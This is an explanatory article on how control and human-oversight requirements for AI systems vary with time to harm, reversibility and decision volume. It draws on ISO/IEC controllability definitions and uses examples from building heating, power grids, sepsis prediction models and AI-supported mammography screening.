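# How control requirements for AI differ between health care, education, energy and other sectors

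## What does it mean for an AI system to be controllable?

An AI system is controllable if someone or something outside it can see what state it is in and change what it does. Engineers wanted ways to stop machines long before AI, but the need has become more pressing as software forecasts, advises and acts in places where mistakes hurt people. The kind of control needed varies between these places. A doctor who gets a wrong warning about a patient can examine the patient and ignore the warning, but an operator whose software has begun to discharge a grid battery at the wrong moment has to stop it quickly.

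Much of the common vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write voluntary technical standards. The introduction to their technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), lists health care, education, clean energy and sustainable living as fields where people already apply AI. According to the introduction, the specification was written because some characteristics of AI make a system's behaviour hard to predict, which can put users and other people at risk. One such characteristic is the "lack of full explanation" in deep neural networks, an example given in an earlier statement of purpose that appears in AI Standards Hub's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a British catalogue entry for the specification.

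### The two conditions

ISO/IEC define controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system works. They require the system to show the controller enough of its state to make control possible, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

To control an AI system, a person must be able to see what it is doing and intervene. For example, AI software might run the heating in an apartment building, using thermometers in the flats and the weather forecast to set when the boiler fires and how hot the water in the pipes gets. A panel in the basement shows the caretaker the water temperature and the current mode, and a switch beside it takes the boiler off automatic. The caretaker needs the switch to intervene if the building overheats, and the panel to judge when to use it.

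A boiler's readings vary continuously, and nobody can control it by watching forty thermometers at once. ISO/IEC describe system states as a mapping from such continuous values onto a set of discrete ones. They recommend that each state be meaningful for the system's job, last long enough to test, and be observable by qualified people, for instance through logs. There should also be defined operations for entering each state. A boiler's states might be heating up, holding, night setting, frost protection and fault. Frost protection is of little use to a caretaker who can see it named on the panel but has no known steps for switching the boiler into it.

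A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, and ISO/IEC count uncertain states among the unsafe ones. If half of a building's thermometers drop off the network, the flats may be comfortable, but nobody can tell, so the building is in an unsafe state until the temperatures can be checked. Switching a system off does not always make it safe. Switching the boiler off is harmless in May, but in a hard January frost it leads to burst pipes, so the safe state then is a low, steady heat.

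The worst case is an out of control state, in which the system cannot receive or execute instructions that would otherwise be feasible. The causes ISO/IEC list include broken communications, defects, a shortage of resources and security problems. The heating could keep the flats at a pleasant 20 degrees throughout and still be out of control, if an instruction to turn it down would have no effect.

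### Who holds the switch

A controller is the authorised person or outside system that performs control through control points. A control point is a part of the AI system's interface, such as a physical switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. The apartment building's control points are the radiator valves, the target temperature on the panel, the basement switch and a remote login for the maintenance firm. The span of control is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. For adjusting comfort, it includes the valves and the target temperature, while for an emergency shutdown it is only the basement switch.

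ISO/IEC use the term engagement for a controller taking over a set of control points, and disengagement for releasing them. Engagement can include a confirmation that the handover has happened. Together, the two steps make up a transfer of control. The transfer does not by itself change how the system runs. If a caretaker takes over from the maintenance firm at 7 a.m., the water stays at the same temperature until the caretaker changes a setting. But the system can be left with nobody in control if the firm's technician logs out, assuming that the caretaker has taken over, while the caretaker assumes that the technician is still in charge. ISO/IEC warn of uncertainty on both sides of a transfer and ask designers to remove or reduce it. A confirmation message on the panel would remove much of that uncertainty here.

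Control also has a cost, which covers the resources an intervention uses, such as time, energy and material, and its external effects, including side effects. If the caretaker runs the boiler by hand for a weekend, the cost includes the caretaker's time, the extra gas burned without the forecast, and perhaps a cold evening on the top floor. This cost matters because people will soon stop using a manual switch that wipes a month of settings each time.

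ISO/IEC leave open who or what controls an AI system, so the controller need not be a person, but on their account the system never controls itself. They treat a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that performs the AI functions and one that does the controlling, and the second counts as an external agent. Many boilers already have a similar arrangement, with a cut-out that turns off the burner when the water passes a fixed temperature, whatever the software has calculated. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, describes the general pattern, in which a supervision function takes over the system once it detects a safety problem. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), rule-based programs already supervise the actions of some generative AI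 systems.

An automatic controller can react at any hour without a person present, but it can't notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. The boiler's cut-out will stop the water from boiling, but it won't stop the software from heating an empty flat to 24 degrees for a month. People still have a role in this kind of control, since someone chose the cut-out temperature. Because the definition requires a controller to be "authorised", an intruder who steers the boiler by guessing the maintenance firm's password is a security problem, not a controller.

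### Control is not oversight, and not explanation

Human oversight, the subject of a European draft standard, means people monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite for oversight, but a system can be controllable without being overseen. For example, a building's heating may have an excellent panel and a working switch but no caretaker to use them. If an employer tells a caretaker to "keep an eye on the heating" but provides no switch, the caretaker has no means of carrying out that duty.

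Some researchers think control requires considerably more than a switch. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) examine "meaningful human control", which grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. They take it to combine human understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that others can trace back to a person. The basement switch lets the caretaker intervene, but it doesn't explain the software or establish who is responsible for the burst pipe. Liu and Xu acknowledge that the concept has no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to use directly in policy or law. The ISO/IEC notion requires less, and an engineer can test for it.

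Explainability is the ability to give people an understandable account of why a system produced an output. ISO/IEC note that controllability can be important where the underlying techniques cannot provide a full explanation. For example, a caretaker can turn off a boiler without knowing why a neural network turned it on. Full explanations might also take a long time to become available. The Bureau of Indian Standards report notes that even decision trees, which engineers traditionally regard as easy to inspect, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications.

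Liu and Xu disagree, arguing that people can intervene effectively only when they understand how the AI reaches its decisions. The disagreement narrows when the intervention is specified. To stop the boiler, the caretaker only needs to know that it is running and where the switch is. To judge whether it should be running at three in the morning, the caretaker also needs to know why it is on, since the boiler may be faulty or frost may be forecast. A line on the panel giving the forecast would be enough for that, without a full account of the network.

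Risk management uses "control" in a sense distinct from these, to refer to an organisation's ability to restrict activities that create risk. A landlord's rule that an engineer must inspect the boiler every autumn is a control in that sense. The rule may be very good, but it gives the caretaker no way to intervene between inspections.

### What happens if nobody does anything

A prediction or recommendation takes effect only if a person acts on it, while an automated decision takes effect unless a person or another controller prevents it. Suppose the heating software in a block of flats predicts at midnight that the top floor will fall to 14 degrees by six. If the caretaker is asleep, the prediction has no effect and the flats get cold. The same happens if the software also recommends starting the boiler at half past four. But if the software starts the boiler at that time without asking,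 it has made an automated decision, and the building is warm when the caretaker wakes up.

The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) treats prediction as the primary output of an AI system, which recommendations, decisions and actions can follow. A prediction can also be about the past, such as why the power failed last week. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, sort outputs into predictions, content such as text and images, recommendations, and decisions. Under the guidelines, recommendations become decisions if they "are automatically applied". In the Commission's example, a recruitment system's suggestion of whom to hire remains a recommendation while people evaluate it.

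Whether an AI system's output is a suggestion, a prediction or a decision depends more on how the system is set up to act on it than on the product's label. The message "Boiler will start at 4:30 unless cancelled" reads like a suggestion, but the boiler will start even if the caretaker is asleep, so it is a decision that the caretaker can veto. A prediction can also become a decision. If a building manager connects the software's fault forecasts to a relay that shuts the boiler down, each forecast above some threshold acts as a decision, even though the model is the same as before.

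A wrong recommendation does harm only if a person follows it, while a wrong decision can do harm by itself unless a controller steps in quickly enough. Rejecting or overriding outputs doesn't help when the software omits something. If it fails to predict a frost, for example, the caretaker has no output to reject and needs an independent source of information, such as a thermometer outside the window.

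The person in the chain may also fail through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The caretaker might, for example, walk through a freezing stairwell and meet three tenants in coats, but still go home because the panel reads "20 °C". Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, counts automation bias and over-reliance among the core problems of generative AI, whose fluent, human-like output can strongly influence how people think and decide. Where the bias is strong enough, a recommendation works much like a decision that the person merely carries out. How often that happens is an empirical question, but a building can pass both ISO/IEC conditions even if it happens often.

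### Loops and levels

A timer that turns on the boiler at five every morning, whatever the temperature, is an open loop because nothing measures the result. In a closed loop, the system measures the effects of its actions and adjusts the next ones, as a thermostat does. Liu and Xu trace the spread of such feedback to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics in the mid-twentieth century. They describe how it changed the human job, for example in airliners with autopilots, where people moved from operating the machine directly to setting its boundaries.

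A closed loop corrects many small errors that an open loop would repeat every day, but it can make other errors worse. If a thermometer hangs next to a draughty window, the software keeps reading 15 degrees and adding heat. The loop can also counteract a person's intervention. If a tenant opens the windows to cool an overheated flat, the reading falls and the boiler fires harder, because the loop treats the open windows as a disturbance to correct. The tenant could instead turn down the target temperature, which is a control point.

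Loops describe how a system acts, and levels of automation describe how much of the job it does without people. The scales have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Later versions include the levels of driving automation in the car industry's standard SAE J3016. For AI in general, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* sets out six levels from ISO/IEC 22989, here with the apartment building added:

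| Level | What the system does | In the apartment building |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | Nothing; the operator fully controls it | The caretaker fires and adjusts the boiler by hand |
| Assistance | Assists the operator | The panel suggests a start time and the caretaker presses the button |
| Partial automation | Runs some sub-functions fully, under outside control | Software holds the water temperature; the caretaker sets the hours |
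| Conditional automation | Sustains a specific performance, with an outside agent ready to take over | Software runs the heating and the caretaker is on call |
| High automation | Performs parts of its mission without outside intervention | Software runs nights and weekends with nobody on call |
| Full automation | Performs its entire mission without outside intervention | Software runs the heating all year, faults included |

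ISO/IEC consider controllability important at every level of automation. A fully automated heating system can run without the caretaker's help, but that does not justify removing the switch.

Scales for AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, tend to start from the user instead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its example is an imagined agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, with the same model and tools at every level. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time. A consultant may be unable to take over, and can only comment, pause the agent and ask for changes. An approver gives permission in specified risky situations. An observer can only monitor,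 according to the summary in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. Because the agent is equally capable at all five levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. The user can also be another AI agent, such as a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist program.

The literature defines "autonomy" inconsistently. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, while the European Commission requires only some independence from human involvement. The ISO/IEC vocabulary standard is much stricter: an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. By that definition, the apartment building's software could run unattended for ten years and still be automated rather than autonomous. It would be autonomous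 if it could change its goal from keeping the flats warm to keeping gas bills low, with nobody able to object.

A system's level of automation also indicates very little about what is at stake. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses a simpler, four-level scale and gives high-frequency trading and robot vacuum cleaners as examples of the highest level. Both run without human intervention, but few people would give them the same emergency stop.

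TS 8200 does not settle such differences between uses, and it was not written for one sector. ISO/IEC intend it mainly as guidance for companies, government agencies and non-profit organisations. It covers levels of controllability, testing, and requirements, including those for systems that keep learning in use. A document this general can define a control point for both a hospital and a bank, but it can hardly set how many seconds a nurse should have to stop an infusion pump.

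## What decides how much control an application needs?

The control an AI application needs depends partly on its time to harm, which is the interval between an error and the point after which nobody can prevent the damage. For example, how long a nurse should have to stop an infusion pump depends on how quickly a wrong dose does damage. The time to harm can be weeks, as when a student loses a university place because of a wrong essay grade, or a fraction of a second, as when a short circuit wrecks a transformer. Control requirements also depend on whether the damage is reversible, whether people can notice the error in time, how many decisions the system makes and whether it has a safe state. Other factors are who bears the harm, who holds the controls and the consequences of a mistaken intervention.

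### The timing condition

A person can prevent the harm only if four delays fit inside the time to harm:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to take over + time to take effect < time to harm*

The time available to correct an error starts when the error occurs, not when the alarm sounds, so late detection leaves less time to respond. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop can fail at any step, for instance when an indicator lags behind events or an action comes at the wrong moment. Intervening adds two separate delays to the response time, one to get hold of the controls and one for them to work.

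The times below are illustrative, and assume that a person does the intervening.

| | AI marks an essay too low | AI's switching plan overloads a power line | AI closes a switch onto a damaged cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 days | 1 minute | 1 second |
| Decide | 7 days | 4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Take over | 1 day | 1 minute | 1 second |
| Take effect | 1 day | 4 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| **Total** | **14 days** | **10 minutes** | **4.1 seconds** |
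| **Time to harm** | **21 days** | **15 minutes** | **0.2 seconds** |

The control an application needs depends partly on whether a person has time to intervene before harm occurs. A student whose university fills its places in three weeks has time for an appeal that takes two. When an overloaded power line heats up and sags towards trees, an operator can relieve it with five minutes to spare. But noticing a short circuit takes a person five times as long as the damage does, so a protective relay has to measure the current and open a circuit breaker automatically.

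Nuclear regulators apply the same test to reactor operators, with no AI involved. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan, 18.0 Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a plant that relies on a manual action should show that the time available exceeds the time required, with a margin. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake of their own. If the margin is small, such as less than 30 minutes, the regulator looks more closely. The time required includes walking, talking and finding the right procedure. The estimate assumes the minimum crew and only the alarms and displays that would still work during the accident.

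By that standard, the five spare minutes on the power line are a small margin, since an operator who opens the wrong switch could need all five to correct the mistake. The time needed to decide also depends on the judgement involved. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a reviewer who can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence.

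### When a person is too slow

If the sum is too long, designers can shorten it with a better alarm or a simpler procedure. They can also lengthen the time to harm. For example, an exam board can hold every grade for two weeks of checking before sending it to universities. If neither is enough, an automatic limit or fallback has to replace the person. The NRC tells applicants to consider automation if manual action cannot succeed. An American nuclear standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, gives time criteria for deciding which safety actions operators may perform and which must be automatic, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec.

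A person with enough time to respond may still not be reliable enough. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, covers alarms in chemical plants and similar industries. It credits a basic safety alarm that depends on an operator's response with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. If an accident would otherwise happen once in 100 years, such an alarm reduces that to once in 1,000 years at best. A plant that needs to reach once in 100,000 years must reduce the risk by another factor of 100 through other means.

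People can still make the decision in advance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes a pre-authorised "action envelope", in which an accountable person sets which actions the machine may take at speed and within what bounds. These actions, such as cutting off a computer that is leaking data, must be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate, and people audit them afterwards. The machine must wait for approval before taking any other action, and may not take it if there is no time to wait. Opening a circuit breaker would fit inside the envelope on most power lines, but perhaps not on the only line to a hospital.

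A fallback needs a trigger as well as a simpler method to switch to. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which applies the mathematics of planning and scheduling to generative AI, describes a fallback in stages. Breaching a hard threshold narrows the range of actions open to the system, and persistent breaches switch it to a conservative policy. If the high-risk state lasts, the system needs human authorisation before it commits to anything. Someone has to build these stages into the system. The EDPS says it is wrong to assume that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations, because a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on.

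Stopping the system can be the wrong fallback, as with the boiler in a hard frost. An aircraft has to keep flying, so the fallback is the pilot's skill. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with too little training and information hesitated or struggled to override it. The EDPS lists this among the causes of two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. When the fallback depends on a person's skill, the control requirements have to include training and practice.

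### Damage that nobody sees or can undo

An exam board can correct a wrong grade and undo almost all the harm if the university still has a place for the student. Other harm is complete before anyone checks. The EDPS mentions software that selects people for arrest and search. Officers may release a suspect after looking into the case, but the arrest has already happened. Control over this kind of harm has to come before the action, even if someone could correct the mistake quickly afterwards.

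An overloaded power line sets off an alarm, but if a grading program takes two points off everyone who writes in a second language, no single essay will show it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, people correct single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns over days or weeks, then retrain or redesign the system. A compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts. A school with plenty of staff for real-time oversight could still miss the deduction for second-language writers.

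The person who controls an AI system is often not the person it can hurt. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares an automated car with an imagined AI system that scores job applicants' video interviews. The car's driver must be ready to take over at any moment, and pedestrians share the danger without having chosen to. Hiring allows far more time to intervene, but the employer sets the pass mark and the applicants never see their scores. An employer who wrongly rejects a good applicant will probably never find out, and the applicant, who has the strongest reason to object, has no way to control the system.

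Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. On this view, it would be unfair to blame a driver for a crash that no driver had time to prevent. The principle alone doesn't give the applicant any control. To have control, the applicant needs a right of appeal and enough information to use it.

### Counting the errors

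In an invented example, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2%, or 200, are wrong. Reviewers notice 60% of the wrong outputs (120) and correct 90% of those (108), which leaves 92 errors. But if they also wrongly override 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, they add 98 errors. Checking all 10,000 outputs therefore reduces the number of errors by only ten, from 200 to 190.

Of three changes made one at a time, halving wrong overrides lowers the total most. The total falls to 178 if the reviewers correct every error they notice, to 154 if they notice 80% of the errors instead of 60%, and to 141 if they halve their wrong overrides to 0.5% of the correct outputs. They would have to notice about 87% of the errors to reach 141 through better detection alone. Wrong overrides matter so much because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. If reviewers wrongly override more than about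 1.1% of the correct outputs, the review adds more errors than it removes.

These rates are hard to improve separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, the problem of telling real signals from noise. People who respond to weaker signs catch more real errors but also raise more false alarms. Reviewers told to be stricter may well raise their catch rate from 60% to 80% and their false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, which would leave the total at 252.

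The count also treats all errors as equally bad, and they rarely are. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that a train that brakes for an object it has mistaken for a person might only be late. Missing a real person can be fatal. Suppose each AI error does ten units of damage and each wrong override does one. Without review, the 200 AI errors would do 2,000 units of damage. Review would nearly halve the total, to 1,018. If the two values were swapped, the same review would raise the damage from 200 units to 1,072.

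The labour of checking is another factor. At two minutes each, 10,000 checks take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one person. The AI's accuracy is a poor guide to how many checks it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

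### Interrupting a process and correcting a case

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes intervening in continuous real-time control, as in a self-parking car, from intervening in case-by-case decisions, as in warehouse software that orders goods. A driver who sees small children coming can pause the parking until they have passed, and a warehouse manager can delay an order until a storm is over. The driver has less time to decide, because the car keeps moving, while the order can usually wait. Some uses fall in between. For example, software may monitor a pump continuously, but the plant operator accepts or rejects each warning that the pump needs replacing.

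Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by mental effort, measured mainly by how much planning they take:

1. Pausing the process, or rejecting a decision for the time being.
2. Taking over the process in detail, or changing the decision.
3. Altering the data, thresholds or rules behind it.
4. Trying out such changes to see what they do.
5. Making changes that apply to a future period or to future cases.
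6. Making changes that affect several connected processes or cases.

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of action and did not test them. But they fit the timing condition, since decisions that involve more planning take longer. The driver of a moving car can use the first two levels and perhaps the third, while the warehouse manager may have time for all six.

An intervention is temporary, whereas an emergency stop shuts the system down and a reconfiguration changes it permanently. The difference matters in trucks with automatic emergency braking, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch the braking system off at such moments and forget to switch it back on, which raises the risk of an accident. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends automatic braking for a set time, with a signal when it comes back on. If drivers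 press the button at every slip road, the system should be reconfigured.

### Choosing a form of control

The main forms of control differ in when a person acts and in what happens if nobody does.

| Form of control | How it works | What favours it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens until a person agrees | Irreversible harm, few decisions, time to wait | Busy reviewers approve everything |
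| Veto during action | The system acts unless a person stops it | Visible errors, enough time, a safe state to stop in | An absent person counts as a consenting one |
| Preset limits | A person decides in advance what the system may do | Short time to harm, many decisions, dangers that people can measure | No limit covers a danger that nobody foresaw |
| Automatic fallback | A simpler method takes over when a signal crosses a threshold | Short time to harm, detectable faults, a safe state | False alarms, or a fallback that no longer works |
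| Later appeal | An affected person asks for a new decision | Reversible harm, errors that the affected person can see | People who don't know about an error can't appeal |
| Withdrawal of the model | The organisation stops using the AI | Errors that recur or show only across many cases | It comes late, and something has to do the AI's work |

Most applications need several of these controls. An appeal can correct a single wrong grade from the essay program, but the program must be withdrawn or retrained to stop it from taking two points off every second-language writer. On the power network, an operator might approve the AI's switching plans hours ahead and be able to veto them while they run, with limits on how much current any plan may send down a line. The relay remains as an automatic fallback.

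Human approval is the obvious choice where harm is irreversible, but it becomes less effective as the number of decisions grows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists automated pre-checks among its remedies. Software checks whatever needs no judgement, such as whether a plan stays within a power line's rated current, and the person considers only the rest. Developers of AI agents still rely heavily on people. According to a study of 86 deployed systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. This reliance is workable for a ten-step task, but much less so for a grid battery that adjusts its output every few seconds.

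### Is more human control always safer?

One might object that these factors don't need weighing because more human control is always safer. A person who can intervene has one more option than a person who can't, and doesn't have to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges that operators have caught real errors by automated systems, though it finds the research mixed overall.

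The argument works only if people use the option well. Suppose the AI in the error count improves, so that 1% of its outputs are wrong instead of 2%, and the reviewers perform as before. The AI alone would make 100 errors, but the reviewers would correct 54 and add 99, leaving 145. Review that slightly reduced errors with the worse model would now increase them. The reviewers may also get worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes the "irony of automation", an idea from older research on human operators: the more capable an automated system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably, especially in the rare cases where intervention matters most.

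Restricting people's choices can improve their decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* reports that, in certain tasks, people working with a machine decided more accurately when they could choose only from a short set of answers it proposed, with a guaranteed probability that the set contained the right one. Adding overseers doesn't always help. When Gaube and colleagues analyzed a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. They also warn that attackers can target oversight arrangements, so adding a control point can give them another way into the system.

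Chin and colleagues argue that people can keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling an AI system. For a grid company, spare lines and independent relays may prevent outages better than a clerk who approves every switching command. The case for keeping direct control is strongest for the power to set limits and withdraw a model, which does little harm when unused and stays useful however good the AI becomes. Before assuming that the power to override single outputs also helps, an organisation should count both the errors that overrides correct and the errors they introduce.

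## What do clinicians need when AI predicts or recommends?

Clinicians can ignore most AI predictions and recommendations, so their more common problem is telling whether an output is wrong while they can still help the patient. In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software depends partly on whether a clinician can check the reasons behind the software's advice.

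A sepsis warning, an AI reading of a mammogram and a language model's advice all leave the treatment to a person. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a society of regulatory professionals, calls this direct control, in which the AI performs a task and then waits for the user to act. Devices that treat patients without waiting need other controls. The three uses differ in what the clinician sees and how much time they have.

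| | Sepsis warning | AI reading of mammograms | Language model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can intervene | The nurse or doctor on the ward; the hospital sets the alert threshold | The radiologist; the screening programme decides which images get a second reader | The doctor who asked |
| What they see | A flag or score, sometimes with contributing factors | The image, with marks on suspicious areas | A written answer, sometimes with sources |
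| How long they have | Often a few hours | Usually days to read the image | Minutes in an emergency, weeks for a chronic illness |
| If they ignore the output | Care continues as it would without the AI | The marks have no effect, but the AI may already have removed the second reader | Nothing happens until the doctor decides |

### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses, and each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.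 So hospitals have good reason to let software search every patient's record for early signs.

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. When a score crosses the hospital's threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who can examine the patient, order tests or dismiss the alert.

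Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked Epic's sepsis scores against 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. A random patient with sepsis had a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.63). Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

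With the threshold at 6, the software raised alerts in 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, and often they already knew about that case. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

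Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, pointed out that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, so a model trained this way learns to predict when they will notice it. The first model also used antibiotics as an input, and a warning that depends on the doctor's own prescription is of little use to the doctor. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

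The evidence is more encouraging for another American system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Results from 2022 covered 590,736 patients it had monitored at five hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before anyone started antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital, after researchers adjusted for how ill they were to begin with.

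This doesn't show that TREWS was the better predictor. The Michigan study measured how well scores separated patients with sepsis from everyone else, whereas the TREWS comparison covered only correct alerts. Patients also weren't randomly assigned to a fast or slow response. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the ward has plenty of staff or because the signs are unmistakable, and either could affect survival. But whatever the effect on deaths, asking clinicians to confirm alerts lets the hospital see which ones nobody has looked at.

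### Thresholds and alert fatigue

Lowering the alert threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. Adjusting the threshold is a way to control the system, but the hospital usually controls that setting, so a nurse who gets too many alerts can only work through them or start ignoring them.

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, after each system had tuned it on data from its own past patients. The new model did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, which ran unseen in the background. For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

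| Health system | Threshold (out of 100) | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Median warning before sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours | 21 |

A hospital can't copy its threshold from another hospital. With a threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed more cases, and with a threshold of 14, Emory would have had more false alarms. The last column looks worse than the share of flagged visits because the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. If each check took five minutes, Michigan's staff would spend almost three hours checking alerts to find one case that would occur within 12 hours. Staff who find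 one case in 35 checks may reasonably start checking less carefully, and this alert fatigue will lead them to dismiss some real cases.

One remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated this and found far fewer alerts, though the remaining ones were no more accurate. Silencing also makes the first alert matter more, because the median warning time at three of the four health systems was shorter than eight hours, so a typical patient there would reach sepsis before the software could raise a second alert. A hospital that silences repeats should therefore check the first alert carefully, for example by having a nurse screen the patient at the bedside, which the researchers recommend for sorting real cases from false alarms.

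Clinicians also need to know when they can't rely on the absence of an alert. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria during that period, and at Emory about 10% did. An emergency department doctor who is reassured by the lack of an alert could miss these patients, and changing the alert threshold would not help.

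By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The four-system study didn't measure whether the better predictions saved lives.

In 2026 the FDA cleared a system from Bayesian Health that monitors adult patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. An earlier device that the FDA used for comparison made a single prediction, and only after a clinician had ordered a blood culture to look for sepsis. The new system shows "Sepsis Risk High" in the patient's record, with a summary of factors that may have contributed.

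In a test on 7,732 hospital visits, Bayesian Health's system flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4%, according to the FDA's *510(k) Summary Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so the 79.4% can include cases in which doctors got no early warning. Only 11.7% of the system's 1,895 flags were correct, which means more than seven wrong flags for every correct one. The company missed its target of showing, with 95% confidence, that the system caught more than 80% of cases, but the FDA cleared it on the evidence as a whole. According to the summary, clinicians should not use the flag as the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis.

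### A second reader for mammograms

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, tested an alternative in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the image, as Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* describes.

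The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are those that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-supported screening was no worse than two human readers, within a margin set in advance. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI (roughly 82 cancers) and 1.76 without (roughly 93), according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

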